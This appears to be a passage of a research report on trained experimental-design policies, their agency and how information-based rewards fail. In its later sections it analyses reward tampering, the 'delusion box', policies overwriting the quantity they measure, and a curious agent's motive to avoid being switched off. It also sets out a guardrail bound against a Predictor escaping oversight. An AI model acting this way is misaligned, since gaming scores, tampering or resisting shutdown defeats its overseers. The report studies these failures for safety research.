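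## Is a trained design policy an agent?

Whether a trained design policy is an agent depends on the test used. Researchers have proposed several tests, based on criteria including what a system can do, how it would respond to a changed world, and what happens inside it. The main case here is a policy whose weights stay fixed after training, as in deep adaptive design. The selector puzzle is a convenient example because its best policy is short: read the selector k, then read the bit it points to.

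### The three pillars

Under LawZero's definition, a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

A design policy's affordances are the designs it is allowed to output. In the source search, it can only choose a point on a plane. The effect of an output depends on the equipment it controls. A number that sets the position of a sensor is harmless in most laboratories, but the same number could do harm if it set the dose of a drug. A language model that asks questions has wider affordances because it can produce any sentence.

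It is less clear whether a design policy is goal-directed. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one that breaks a symmetry by favouring one outcome over another. A design policy leaves one symmetry intact, because its training score rewards learning that z is 0 and learning that z is 1 equally. But the score favours outcomes that settle the value of z over outcomes that leave it uncertain.

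Fornasiere and colleagues do not count accuracy as a goal for a classifier trained on log-likelihood, on the grounds that its objective follows naturally from making observations. The score in deep adaptive design also consists of log-likelihoods, but the exemption doesn't extend to a design policy, because the policy raises its score by changing which data are produced. A classifier can raise its score only by changing what it predicts about the data it receives.

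The policy has some intelligence, but it is narrow. The network for the source search has about 5,000 weights and can only search for sources. A small design policy is clearly goal-directed but has few affordances and little general intelligence, so it is only weakly agentic. A language model trained to ask informative questions is more agentic because it has more affordances and more general intelligence.

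### A memory outside the network

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned more specifically that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its own outputs and new observations back into the next query. They write that an agent typically carries a persistent internal state, which stores its goals and facts about itself and its situation, and updates this state as observations arrive. They say Scientist AI should have no such state, and that each query should go to a "fresh instance" so that two identical queries always get the same answer.

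A design policy works in just this way. In the selector puzzle, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The laboratory gives the network an empty history, and the network returns "read k".
2. The laboratory reads k and finds that it points to x₂.
3. The laboratory gives the network a history containing the design "read k" and the result "x₂". The network returns "read x₂".

The second query contains the network's earlier output and a new observation. The network stores nothing between queries, so the laboratory could load a new copy for each one and get the same designs. The network alone therefore satisfies the rule about fresh instances. But the laboratory keeps the history, which serves as the memory, so the network and the history together form the loop that Bengio and colleagues want to avoid.

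This result is weaker evidence of agency than it first appears. Persistent state is a concern in the paper because it could give a system awareness of its situation and a place to keep hidden goals. A list of sensor positions and readings has little room for either, and the policy starts each investigation with an empty history. A language-model policy's history is a conversation, which could contain much more.

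The loop is also very common. Greedy design has one, because it carries the posterior from each experiment to the next. A doctor creates one by asking Scientist AI which test to run and including the result in the next day's query. The research cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose also has one, although humans run the experiments and the results return to the system through its training data. Any method that adapts to results needs such a loop, so the feedback test separates adaptive design from fixed design, but it doesn't separate a policy that plans from a greedy one.

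Bengio and colleagues want to avoid the loop at least when users need Scientist AI to have no agency at all, but they do not rule it out in every use. They also warn that a system designing real experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain. To prevent this, they propose leaving such tampering out of the experiment's scope and treating the AI's own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

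### Would different effects lead to different choices?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse that usually finds cheese on its right will start going left if it learns that the cheese has been moved. By contrast, a rock may be the ideal size to block a pipe, but it won't adjust if someone widens the pipe.

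Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. If the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. By the same reasoning, they consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy's weights no longer change.

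The selector puzzle gives the same result. Suppose a technician rewires the selector's display so that it shows x₁ when k points to x₂, and x₂ when k points to x₁. The frozen policy still reads whichever bit the display shows, which is now always the wrong one. Its two readings contain no information about z, even for an experimenter who knows about the rewiring. If the experimenter corrects the simulator and retrains the policy, the policy will learn to read the other bit and gain the full bit of information. The test gives this result whether training uses reinforcement learning or gradients through the simulator.

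A greedy method calculates every choice from the likelihood, so once the experimenter enters the corrected likelihood, the method's next choice takes the change into account. This makes it more of an agent than the frozen policy under the causal test, even though it plans only one experiment ahead.

The test's result can depend on how the analyst models the problem. In the source search, the hidden positions of the sources determine the reading at each location. If the sources were elsewhere, the frozen policy's first few readings would differ, and it would then measure in different places. That looks like adapting to a change in what its actions do, but whether it counts depends on whether the analyst treats the positions as an ordinary hidden variable or as part of the mechanism that links designs to outcomes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticize the causal test for this reason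 in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They show that the same mouse can be described with or without separate variables for the mechanisms, and that the test identifies an agent only in the version that has them. MacDermott also worked on the causal test and on the 2025 Scientist AI paper.

Two other examples from Kenton and colleagues are relevant to design policies. One is a system that recommends content and is trained on a model of the user instead of real clicks. An earlier analysis had judged this safe because the system seemed to have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that the developers probably fitted the model to data from real users. If people reacted differently to the content, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its influence on real people, although it never trained on them directly.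 Similarly, if scientists fit a simulator to laboratory data and train a policy on it, changes in the real instrument can affect the policy through the simulator, so training on simulated experiments does not by itself isolate the policy from the real effects of its designs.

The other example pairs a critic, like the one in the method of Blau and colleagues, with an actor network. The critic's only objective is to be accurate, and the actor's is to choose what the critic rates highly. Neither has the reward as its objective, yet Kenton and colleagues conclude that the two together are trying to influence the reward and the state of the world. A part that only predicts can therefore belong to an agent if another part acts on its predictions.

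### How well does a goal predict the choices?

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that gives a number instead of a yes or no. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The measure compares two predictions of the system's choices. One assumes that the system pursues a certain goal with some degree of reliability, and the other assumes that it chooses at random:

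goal-directedness = average of [log p(choice | goal) − log p(choice | random)]

The goal-based prediction assumes the level of reliability that best fits the observed behaviour. With two options, random choice gives each a probability of 1/2. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69 nats (log 2), the maximum for one choice between two options. A system that cannot influence the goal scores zero.

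The selector puzzle is small enough to work out by hand. The experimenter has three options for the first reading and two for the second. The table gives the goal-directedness, in nats, of three policies for each of two possible goals.

| Policy | Goal: information about z after one reading | Goal: information about z after both readings |
|---|---|---|
| Two different readings at random | 0 | 0 |
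| Greedy, always starting with x₁ | 0.41 | 0 |
| Planned: k, then the bit it points to | 1.10 | 1.79 |

When the goal is information after both readings, the planned policy scores 1.79 nats. This is log 6, the maximum, because there are six ways to make the two choices and only the planned one always reveals z. The greedy policy scores zero for this goal. It gains half a bit on average, but so does a policy that picks two different readings at random, so this gain is no evidence that the greedy policy pursues the goal. When the goal is information after one reading, the greedy policy scores 0.41 nats. From this goal, we can predict that the policy will start with x₁ or x₂, but not which.

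Since k reveals nothing about z by itself, the planned policy gives up all the immediate information to gain more later. It still scores 1.10 nats for the information after one reading because the measure ignores direction. A policy that reliably makes the worst choice scores as high as one that reliably makes the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such policies a negative score instead.

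These results depend heavily on the choice of goal. If the goal is information about x₁, x₂ and k together, all three policies score zero, because any two different readings give 2 bits. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy, even a thermostat's, gets the maximum score if the goal can be defined in terms of the policy's own actions. They recommend treating the score as evidence about goal-directedness with respect to the chosen variables, and they warn that a low score might mean only that the evaluator chose the wrong variables.

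The measure also describes a policy's behaviour only in the conditions tested. In the rewired puzzle, the frozen policy always ends up with no information about z, the worst possible result. It would again score 1.79 nats, but this time as if its goal were to avoid learning z. Someone who knew how it was trained would say instead that it was applying an old rule in a new situation. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a network might help distinguish such accidental goals from real ones.

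Design policies suit this measure well in one respect, because calculating it requires running many different policies in the same environment, and every design policy already comes with a simulator. For large problems, the calculation may still take too much computation.

### Does the network search for a plan?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. An optimizer is a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training can search for a good network, but the resulting network may not do any searching itself. If it is an optimizer, the paper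 calls it a mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective may differ from the one used in training.

Some design methods are built to optimize, including step-by-step greedy design and the tree search of Guo and colleagues. A frozen design network has no explicit search procedure, so the question is whether it has learned to do something similar internally.

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when this is likely. Suppose that the network has to handle N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and that training can spend a total effort P. Building a network that can apply an amount of search x to each situation costs f(x) of that effort. The rest goes into tuning the network for the N situations, so the total benefit per situation is

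(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training does best by tuning the network's responses directly when N is small. As N grows, each response gets less tuning, and learning a general ability to search becomes worthwhile. This is a toy model, but it suggests that a small network trained on a single simulator is less likely to develop search than a policy meant for many kinds of experiment. The paper also predicts that search is more likely in larger networks and in those that can store intermediate results.

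There were no clear examples of learned search when the paper appeared, but researchers have since found evidence of it in networks that play games. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The network learned by trial and error, without an explicit model of the game. The researchers asked whether it forms plans, evaluates them by their consequences, and acts on them.

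The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal activity and predict the direction in which it would later push a box off each square. These did far better than classifiers that received only the board. The decoded plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network revised them when a route turned out to be blocked. By altering the activity that represented a plan, they could make the network follow a different one.

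In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. They found 59 internal channels that store planned moves. Erasing the information these channels carried from one step to the next lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The researchers describe the network as a mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent.

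They also found a small difference between the network's internal objective and its training reward. The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but the activity that represents a plan doesn't encode the plan's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter plan links the box to the target sooner. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

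A network that looks ahead may not act on the result, so finding a plan inside it is not enough to predict what it will do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without its usual external search. In thousands of puzzles, the middle layers found the winning move and the last layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The look-ahead was working normally. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

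It is unclear whether anyone has examined a design network in this way. The results described earlier cover which designs the policies choose and how much information they gain. This behaviour can't settle the question, because a spiral search for a hidden source might come from look-ahead or from a fixed routine that worked in training.

The method of Bush and colleagues could be adapted to test whether a design policy plans ahead. Researchers would train a classifier to predict a later measurement from the network's internal activity and check whether it beats a classifier that sees only the history. They would then alter the activity to see whether the next design changes. Later designs depend on results that don't exist yet, so a plan would have to take the form "if the signal is strong, measure nearby, and otherwise move on", which is harder to detect than a single route across a board.

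A small design network probably does less search than these game-playing networks. The Sokoban network carries information from move to move and performs nine layers of computation for each action. The network in deep adaptive design keeps no internal state between experiments and has far fewer weights. This argument does not apply to language-model policies, which can compare possible questions in writing before choosing one.

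### The case for calling it a table

All this may make a design policy sound more mysterious than it is. The best policy for the selector puzzle fits in a table with three rows:

| History so far | Next design |
|---|---|
| Empty | Read k |
| k points to x₁ | Read x₁ |
| k points to x₂ | Read x₂ |

A hospital might use a similar table to set a drug's dose from a patient's weight and latest blood test. Someone worked out the entries in advance to get the best results, and a nurse looks up the patient's row. Nobody would call the table an agent. A policy for choosing ten yes/no questions needs a table with 1,023 rows, one for each possible history of answers before a question. A neural network is a compact way to store such a table, and storing the table in a network doesn't give it desires.

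On this view, the policy is just the solution to a statistics problem. Hubinger and colleagues would agree about the table itself, since they write that a model which learns a separate output for every input is never a mesa-optimizer. In deep adaptive design, the first measurement doesn't depend on a calculation about the present case. The history is always empty at that point, so every investigation starts with the same design.

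Choosing actions for their results is not enough to make a policy an agent. Greedy design does this too, and statisticians have used it for decades without worrying that their software was an agent. Even in a fixed plan, every experiment may have been chosen by calculating its effects. If this were enough for agency, the term would cover much of applied statistics and would no longer distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones.

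### Acting now for later gain

The reply to this argument is that planning changes which actions a policy takes. A greedy method would never start by reading k, but the planned policy does so because of what that lets it do afterwards. Foster and colleagues similarly call greedy design myopic because it "fails to reason about its own future actions".

This matters because the usual argument about dangerous agents rests on such steps, as when an agent seeks power because it will help later. Reading k is a harmless step of the same form. The bioreactor policy provides a physical example, since keeping the culture fed is not part of its score, but a starved culture would make later measurements uninformative. A greedy method would favor feeding the culture only if that made the next measurement more informative.

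A defender of the table can answer that tables may contain such steps too. A dosing table might begin with a small test dose, which does little for the patient but helps the doctor choose the next dose. On this view, the foresight belongs to whoever made the table. That seems right about the network, but it doesn't make the policy's effects any less like a planner's. Similarly, a player who followed a complete table of winning chess moves would win even though the table does no thinking.

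The table can't deal with anything its maker left out. If the rules of chess changed, it would still give moves for the old game, just as the frozen policy keeps reading the wrong bit after the rewiring. A policy that can't find new ways around an obstacle is less worrying than one that can. Methods that retrain the policy during the experiment, or search ahead before each choice, lose some of this protection because they can plan again in response to events, although only within what their models represent.

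A frozen design policy is probably best described as carrying out a plan that the training process made. Most of the agency lies in training, and the policy retains a set of responses that training selected for their long-term results.

| Test | Verdict on a frozen design policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three pillars | Weakly agentic | Its training favours informative outcomes, but its affordances and intelligence are narrow |
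| Feedback loop | An agent when combined with its history | Each query contains its earlier designs and their results |
| Causal test | Not an agent, though the training process is | Its fixed weights can't adjust if designs begin to have different effects |
| Goal-directedness measure | Strongly goal-directed in the selector puzzle | The goal of learning z predicts both of its choices |
| Internal search | Unknown for trained networks, and no for a simple table | The answer depends on computations that behaviour doesn't reveal |

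## What can go wrong when information is the reward?

Training shapes a design policy to raise its score, but a high score does not always mean the experimenter has learned something. The simulator may be wrong, the score may be a poor estimate of information, or the policy may be able to raise the score without measuring anything. An experiment can also do harm that the score leaves out. Researchers have measured the effects of wrong simulators and poor scores in computer experiments. Support for the other two failures comes mostly from arguments and worked examples.

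### When the simulator is wrong

In the rewired selector puzzle, the frozen policy always reads the wrong bit. An experimenter who still trusts the old simulator takes that bit to be z and concludes that the two readings provided a full bit of information, but the answer is wrong half the time. The experimenter can't detect the mistake from the readings, because every possible pair has the same probability under the old simulator and the new wiring.

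Seeking information can also lead an experimenter away from the data that would expose an error in its model. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, tested a case where the experimenter assumes a straight line but the true relationship is the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x². Suppose x ranges from 0 to 4. With equal noise everywhere and a broad prior, the most informative places to measure a straight line are the two ends. The curve equals 1 at both ends, so the fitted line is flat at 1, although the curve rises to 3 in the middle. The fitted line's average squared error over the range is 2.13, while the best possible straight line, flat at 2.33, has an error of 0.36. More data won't fix this, because under the straight-line model the information gain of a measurement doesn't depend on earlier results, so no result would lead the method to measure the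 middle.

Tang and colleagues split the error of a fitted model, f̂, into three parts. They use the true function, f*, and the best function that the assumed model allows, f̄:

(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

Each part is an average over the situations in which people will use the model. Only a better model can reduce the first part, which is 0.36 in the example. The second part comes from the choice of data and makes up the rest. The third part is zero here but can be positive in nonlinear models. When it is positive, the data push the fit further in the direction where the model was already wrong. Tang and colleagues suspect that this effect caused the standard method's error to rise slightly as it took more measurements in a simulated source search with a wrong model.

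Their remedy favours designs that are informative, resemble the conditions of later use and offset the model's error. It had the lowest error in their source search and in a study of when to take blood samples after a drug dose. But *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) found the same rule far worse than the alternatives on a drug-timing problem with other kinds of model error, so protecting against one kind evidently doesn't protect against every other.

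Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood with a loss function that gives less weight to readings far from the model's predictions, and they use it both to update beliefs and to choose designs. In a source search where some readings were corrupted, standard design failed to locate both objects, but the robust version found them. Robust updating on data from standard designs gave worse results, so the choice of designs mattered too. The robust method learns more slowly, and on the drug-timing problem it did better than the standard method when the model was wrong but worse when the model was right.

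Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the problem as a game. The experimenter picks a design, and an imaginary opponent picks the least informative reality within a set distance of the model. The solution has a setting, α, that runs from 1 (full trust in the model) down towards 0. The experimenter raises the likelihood to the power α before applying Bayes' rule, so each result shifts beliefs less. For α close to 1, the score for a design is approximately

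robust EIG ≈ EIG − (1 − α)/2 × variance of the information gain

This favours designs whose gain is steady over designs that sometimes gain a lot and sometimes little.

One test used a simulated trial that divides 100 people between two versions of a product to estimate each version's success rate. The model assumes that people respond independently, but in the simulation chance shifts the rate for a whole group at once, so adding people to the group can't average the shift away. The standard best design had a typical error of 0.106, barely better than the 0.109 for random splits. With robust updating, random splits had an error of about 0.090 and the robust best design 0.071.

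However, that design puts all 100 people in one group. It reduces the combined error in the two rates but provides no data on the other version, so it would be useless for comparing the two. Making an objective robust doesn't ensure that it measures what the user wants to know.

The methods in these studies choose designs without a trained policy. A frozen policy can also fail on histories unlike those it was trained on. This happened with the original policy of Hedman and colleagues and with the language model trained only on mammals.

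When the error lies where the policy never looks, someone has to try designs that the policy would not choose. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator who uses a simulator to choose profitable actions, such as how much stock a store should order, while real demand drifts. When a store sells out, the operator learns that demand was at least as large as the order, but not whether a larger order would have sold. Refitting the simulator to such data can therefore leave the error in place. If the drift affects only an action that the policy never takes, the total loss grows with the square of time, so it roughly quadruples when the policy runs twice as long. These policies seek profit rather than information, but the straight-line method can also miss errors in the middle of its range because it never tests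 there.

### When the score is a poor estimate of information

The contrastive score of deep adaptive design has a ceiling of log(L + 1), where L is the number of rivals. Near this ceiling, the score barely distinguishes good policies from better ones. For example, with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, a policy that always narrows them to 32 gains 5 bits, and one that always finds the right hypothesis gains 10. With seven rivals, the ceiling is 3 bits. A rival drawn from the prior fits the results of the first policy's experiments with probability 1/32 and the second's with probability 1/1,024. The average scores are 2.79 and 2.99 bits, so the 5-bit difference shrinks to 0.20 bits, which random variation between training batches could easily hide.

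Because of the ceiling, each additional bit requires about twice as many rivals, and Huan and colleagues urge caution when the information is high or the samples are few. Ivanova and colleagues cite a broader result that any reliable lower bound that makes no assumptions about the distributions needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the information.

One way around this is to replace the rivals with a trained network, as *Statistically Efficient Bayesian Sequential Experiment Design via Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Entropy Estimators* (2023) proposes. Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also reward the policy using a network's estimate of the posterior, q. But an inexact q lowers the score, as *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) shows, and *Bayesian Adaptive Calibration and Optimal Design* (2024) gives the size of the gap:

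score(π) = total EIG(π) − average over histories of KL(true posterior ‖ q)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A policy can therefore raise its score by gathering more information or by producing histories that are easier for the network to interpret.

The second way can earn more reward. Suppose a source is at one of eight equally likely positions, −4 to −1 or 1 to 4, and one measurement is left. Measuring at the centre reveals the source's distance, which leaves two positions and gains 2 bits. Measuring which side the source is on leaves four positions and gains 1 bit. But suppose the network can represent only a single unbroken run of positions, all equally likely. After the side measurement, its estimate is exact and the score is 1 bit. After a distance reading of 3, it has to cover all six positions from −3 to 3. Averaged over the four possible distances, the distance measurement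 scores only 0.85 bits. The side measurement therefore earns more reward, although the distance measurement yields twice as much information.

Training the policy and the network together could strengthen this bias, because the network learns from the histories that the policy produces and so becomes better at interpreting them. *Bayesian Experimental Design via Score Matching* (Phillips, Kerrigan and Rainforth, 2026) points out that joint training is avoidable. The correct posterior depends only on the designs and outcomes, not on which policy chose the designs. A network can therefore train first on randomly chosen designs and stay fixed while the policy trains.

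Their experiments come close to measuring the problem. They trained policies on several scores and evaluated every policy the same way. The task was to find either two sources on a plane or ten sources in three dimensions, using 30 measurements. The table gives lower bounds on the information gained, in nats.

| Basis of the training score | Two sources | Ten sources |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals drawn from the prior | 10.12 | 8.82 |
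| Ten times as many rivals | 10.83 | 9.14 |
| Posterior network trained with the policy | 11.52 | 8.18 |
| Posterior network trained first | 11.11 | 7.08 |
| Outcome network trained first | 4.51 | 3.31 |
| Gradient network trained first | 10.81 | 9.45 |

The first two rows show the effect of a loose bound. More rivals led to better policies on both tasks, although the second row also used ten times as many likelihood evaluations as any other row.

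Posterior networks did best with two sources but fell behind with ten, where the posterior covers 30 unknown coordinates and is much harder to learn. This fits the formula for the gap. The feedback between policy and network did no visible harm, since training them together worked better than training the network first. The comparison doesn't show whether the policies chose experiments because the results were easy for their networks to interpret. To test this, researchers would need to have a policy choose among equally informative experiments whose results its network can interpret more or less well.

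The outcome network predicts the overall probability of each outcome. Its errors raise the score, making it an upper bound, so the policy can get a high score from experiments whose outcomes the network predicts badly. That may explain the very low figures in its row, which Phillips and colleagues call surprising. Their own method, in the last row, learns how the logarithm of the outcome's probability changes with the outcome and the design. This gives the gradient needed to train the policy without using a bound.

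Even an unbiased score can mislead if it is noisy, because a search for the highest score tends to find designs that the score overestimates. Abdulsamad and colleagues compared ordinary optimization of a noisy score with a method that spreads its choice over several designs, with a penalty for moving too far from a uniform choice. On a regression problem with ten unknowns, the designs from ordinary optimization fell about 10% short of the best possible value, and those from the second method about 2%. This gives some support to the 2025 plan for an experiment generator that samples designs instead of always taking the top one. But the second method's settings kept its choices close to the best design, so the result doesn't support sampling in direct proportion to information gain.

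### Changing the answer instead of finding it

The experiments so far have not changed the unknown quantity. We now give the selector puzzle an action that overwrites both bits with 0. After this action, z is 0 whichever bit k points to, and anyone who knows the action was taken can be certain of that. For each of two actions, the table compares a score that rewards certainty about the final value of z with one that rewards information about its original value.

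| Actions | Certainty about final z (bits) | Information about original z (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Read k, then the bit it points to | 1 | 1 |
| Read x₁, then k | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Read k, then overwrite | 1 | 0 |
| Overwrite, then read anything | 1 | 0 |

Under the first score, overwriting earns as much in total as an honest investigation. The honest plan gains nothing from its first action and 1 bit from its second, while a plan that starts by overwriting gains the full bit from its first action. Any discount factor below 1 then makes overwriting the better choice, and so does any penalty per action if the policy may stop early. The discounting that Blau and colleagues used for practical reasons would have this effect here.

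The score in deep adaptive design belongs to the second kind, because training draws the hidden truth before the first experiment. After an overwrite, every bit reads 0 under the truth and every rival, so the readings add nothing to the score. This protection depends on the simulator, though. If the simulator wrongly treats the overwriting action as a way to read both bits at once, the action looks like the best measurement available. The experimenter then gets two zeros, concludes that the original z was 0, and is wrong half the time.

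The danger is greatest when the policy can influence the target. If the target in the bioreactor study had been the number of living cells at the end, killing them all would have made the answer easy to predict. A leading question in a survey can likewise produce the opinion that it is meant to measure. The design policies described earlier all targeted quantities that stayed fixed during the experiments, so none of them tested this failure.

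Defining the target as its value before the first action removes the reward for overwriting, but it doesn't reward the policy for preserving anything. Once the policy has read k and the right bit, it can destroy both bits without losing any reward.

### Tampering with the source of information

Instead of investigating the unknown quantity, a policy could also tamper with the instrument, the records or the program that calculates the score. Bengio and colleagues warned of such tampering in 2025. They argued that an agent that gains control of its reward mechanism can give itself the maximum reward, and then has a motive to protect that arrangement. They note that one developer had already observed unsuccessful attempts by a model, though this is evidence about AI agents in general rather than about experimental design.

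If the score is the true expected information gain, corrupting a reading can't raise it. Let d be any change to the reading y that doesn't itself use θ. Then

information about θ in d(y) ≤ information about θ in y

A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees provides no information about the temperature, and neither does one that displays random numbers. So a policy has no incentive to tamper with its instruments if it scores its experiments with a correct model of the tampering.

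In a real laboratory, however, the true θ is unknown, so nobody can use it to calculate the score. Someone who wanted to keep training a policy on real experiments would need a substitute, such as how narrow the estimated posterior has become, and the policy would then be rewarded for apparent certainty. For example, an instrument might have a self-test mode that returns the same value every time. If the analysis program estimates the instrument's noise from the spread of the readings, identical readings make that estimate almost zero. The estimated posterior then becomes very narrow, and self-test readings score better than real ones.

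Bengio and colleagues propose leaving tampering out of the modelled world, which works best for a policy with a short list of possible designs. If training never includes the self-test mode, nothing in training rewards its use. But the real instrument still has that mode, and if the policy or a technician activates it by accident, a model that leaves it out will treat the readings as genuine. Including tampering in the model makes it possible to recognize, and a true information score would not reward it. Leaving tampering out is therefore more useful when the score is only a substitute for the true one. In either case, a policy with frozen weights can't learn new ways to tamper.

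### Knowledge-seeking agents and the delusion box

The argument that information seekers have little reason to deceive themselves is older than trained design policies. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. According to the summary of their analysis in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), an agent trained by reinforcement learning uses the box because it expects the maximum reward of 1 at every step with the box and a lower average without it. An agent that seeks correct predictions also uses the box, because it can make the agent's observations easy to predict.

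Ring and Orseau argued that a knowledge-seeking agent, which values what it couldn't have predicted, would not consistently use the box. If the agent writes the box's program, it already knows the output, while the outside world can still surprise it. *Model-based Utility Functions* notes that these arguments are formal in style but not complete proofs.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the argument can hold if the box cannot generate every observation at random with equal probability. Otherwise, an agent that values surprise might stay inside and watch random noise. Expected information gain, the score used for design policies, is safer in this respect when the model is right, because pure noise scores zero.

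The argument depends on the agent recognizing a delusion when it encounters one. The rewired selector and the self-test mode both mislead an experimenter whose model doesn't include them. The argument also depends on the agent valuing actual knowledge, but a trained policy responds to whatever its score measured in training. If a network supplied that score, experiments that are easy to interpret could have an advantage even without tampering.

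An agent that resists self-deception can still be harmful. A capable knowledge seeker would have a reason to protect its instruments, acquire better ones and avoid being switched off, because each would help it learn more. This reasoning applies Bengio and colleagues' general argument about subgoals to curiosity. A small network that chooses sensor positions has no way to do any of these things.

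### Harms and costs outside the score

An information score can favour a harmful experiment even when the simulator is accurate and nobody tampers with anything. Consider a trial that looks for the highest dose of a drug that patients can tolerate. For simplicity, assume that this limit is the same for everyone and that any higher dose causes a toxic reaction. If p is the predicted probability of a reaction at a given dose, the information gain from treating one patient is the entropy of the outcome:

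EIG = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information gain is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 1/2, so the most informative dose has an even chance of poisoning the patient. A dose with a 10% chance gains 0.47 bits. Here the score leaves out the harm and also gives dangerous doses high values, because doses near the limit are the most informative and among the most dangerous.

One remedy is to subtract a price for each reaction, measured in bits. With a price of λ, the best dose for a single experiment has a reaction probability of

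p = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

With a penalty of 3 bits, the probability falls to 1 in 9, and with 10 bits to about 1 in 1,000. No finite penalty makes it zero, so a builder who wants to rule out doses above a certain risk needs a limit instead.

Adding a limit to a policy after training can make it explore poorly. Guo and colleagues show this in a source search where consecutive measurements had to be close together. When the software blocked an existing policy's forbidden choices, the policy ended up in situations that were absent from its training. Their planning method avoids this problem, but someone still has to specify the limit.

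Limits also depend on correct predictions of harm. Parikh and colleagues set a budget for the loss that their operator may risk by trying new actions, but they calculate that loss with the recalibrated simulator. They prove that the budget bounds the procedure's actual loss if the system has not changed. They can't guarantee this after an unexpected change, which is when new experiments are most valuable.

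Their proposal also limits exposure by having the operator assign random actions to only a sample of units for a fixed period, rather than letting every unit try new actions for as long as the system runs. In a simulated fleet of vending machines where stocking mistakes were expensive, such experiments did best in most scenarios once the shift in demand had reached many machines. When the shift affected only a few machines and did not show up in the operator's ordinary data, refitting the simulator to those data without an experiment did best.

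## Which safety claims survive adding a design policy?

The previous section described failures of the design policy, but the formal safety argument for Scientist AI covers only the Predictor. Whether that argument still helps when the two work together depends on what it assumes about the Predictor's training, its data and the questions it receives.

### The argument for the Predictor

Bengio and colleagues (2026) start from a fixed dataset. They train the Predictor to match the exact Bayesian posterior for that dataset, and the training loss is zero only when its answers do. A real Predictor will always make some errors, and these could form a pattern that leads to serious harm, for example by rating every step of a harmful plan as safe.

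The argument limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor:

1. The designers choose a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human oversight.
2. A guardrail checks each answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of H by a set amount, α, or more. The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)).
3. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, using it raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with withholding every answer.
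4. All possible Predictors fall into bands, and those in the same band have nearly the same training loss.
5. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
6. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction of a band.

The result is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is that after training, the dangerous fraction of every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be larger. For example, if at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

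The safety claim therefore depends on whether the two factors are small. R_shell may be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies for each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, so this number is only an illustration.

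The argument for a small C_bad is that training provides no information about where the dangerous Predictors are. Training could still favour them by accident if they share a feature it rewards. Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove it.

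### What consequence-invariance rules out

Consequence-invariant training is the reason to expect no such hint. No signal may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. The rule also applies when developers choose among saved versions of the network. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. Training can penalize it for giving the wrong probability of an epidemic, but not for giving an answer that makes an epidemic more likely.

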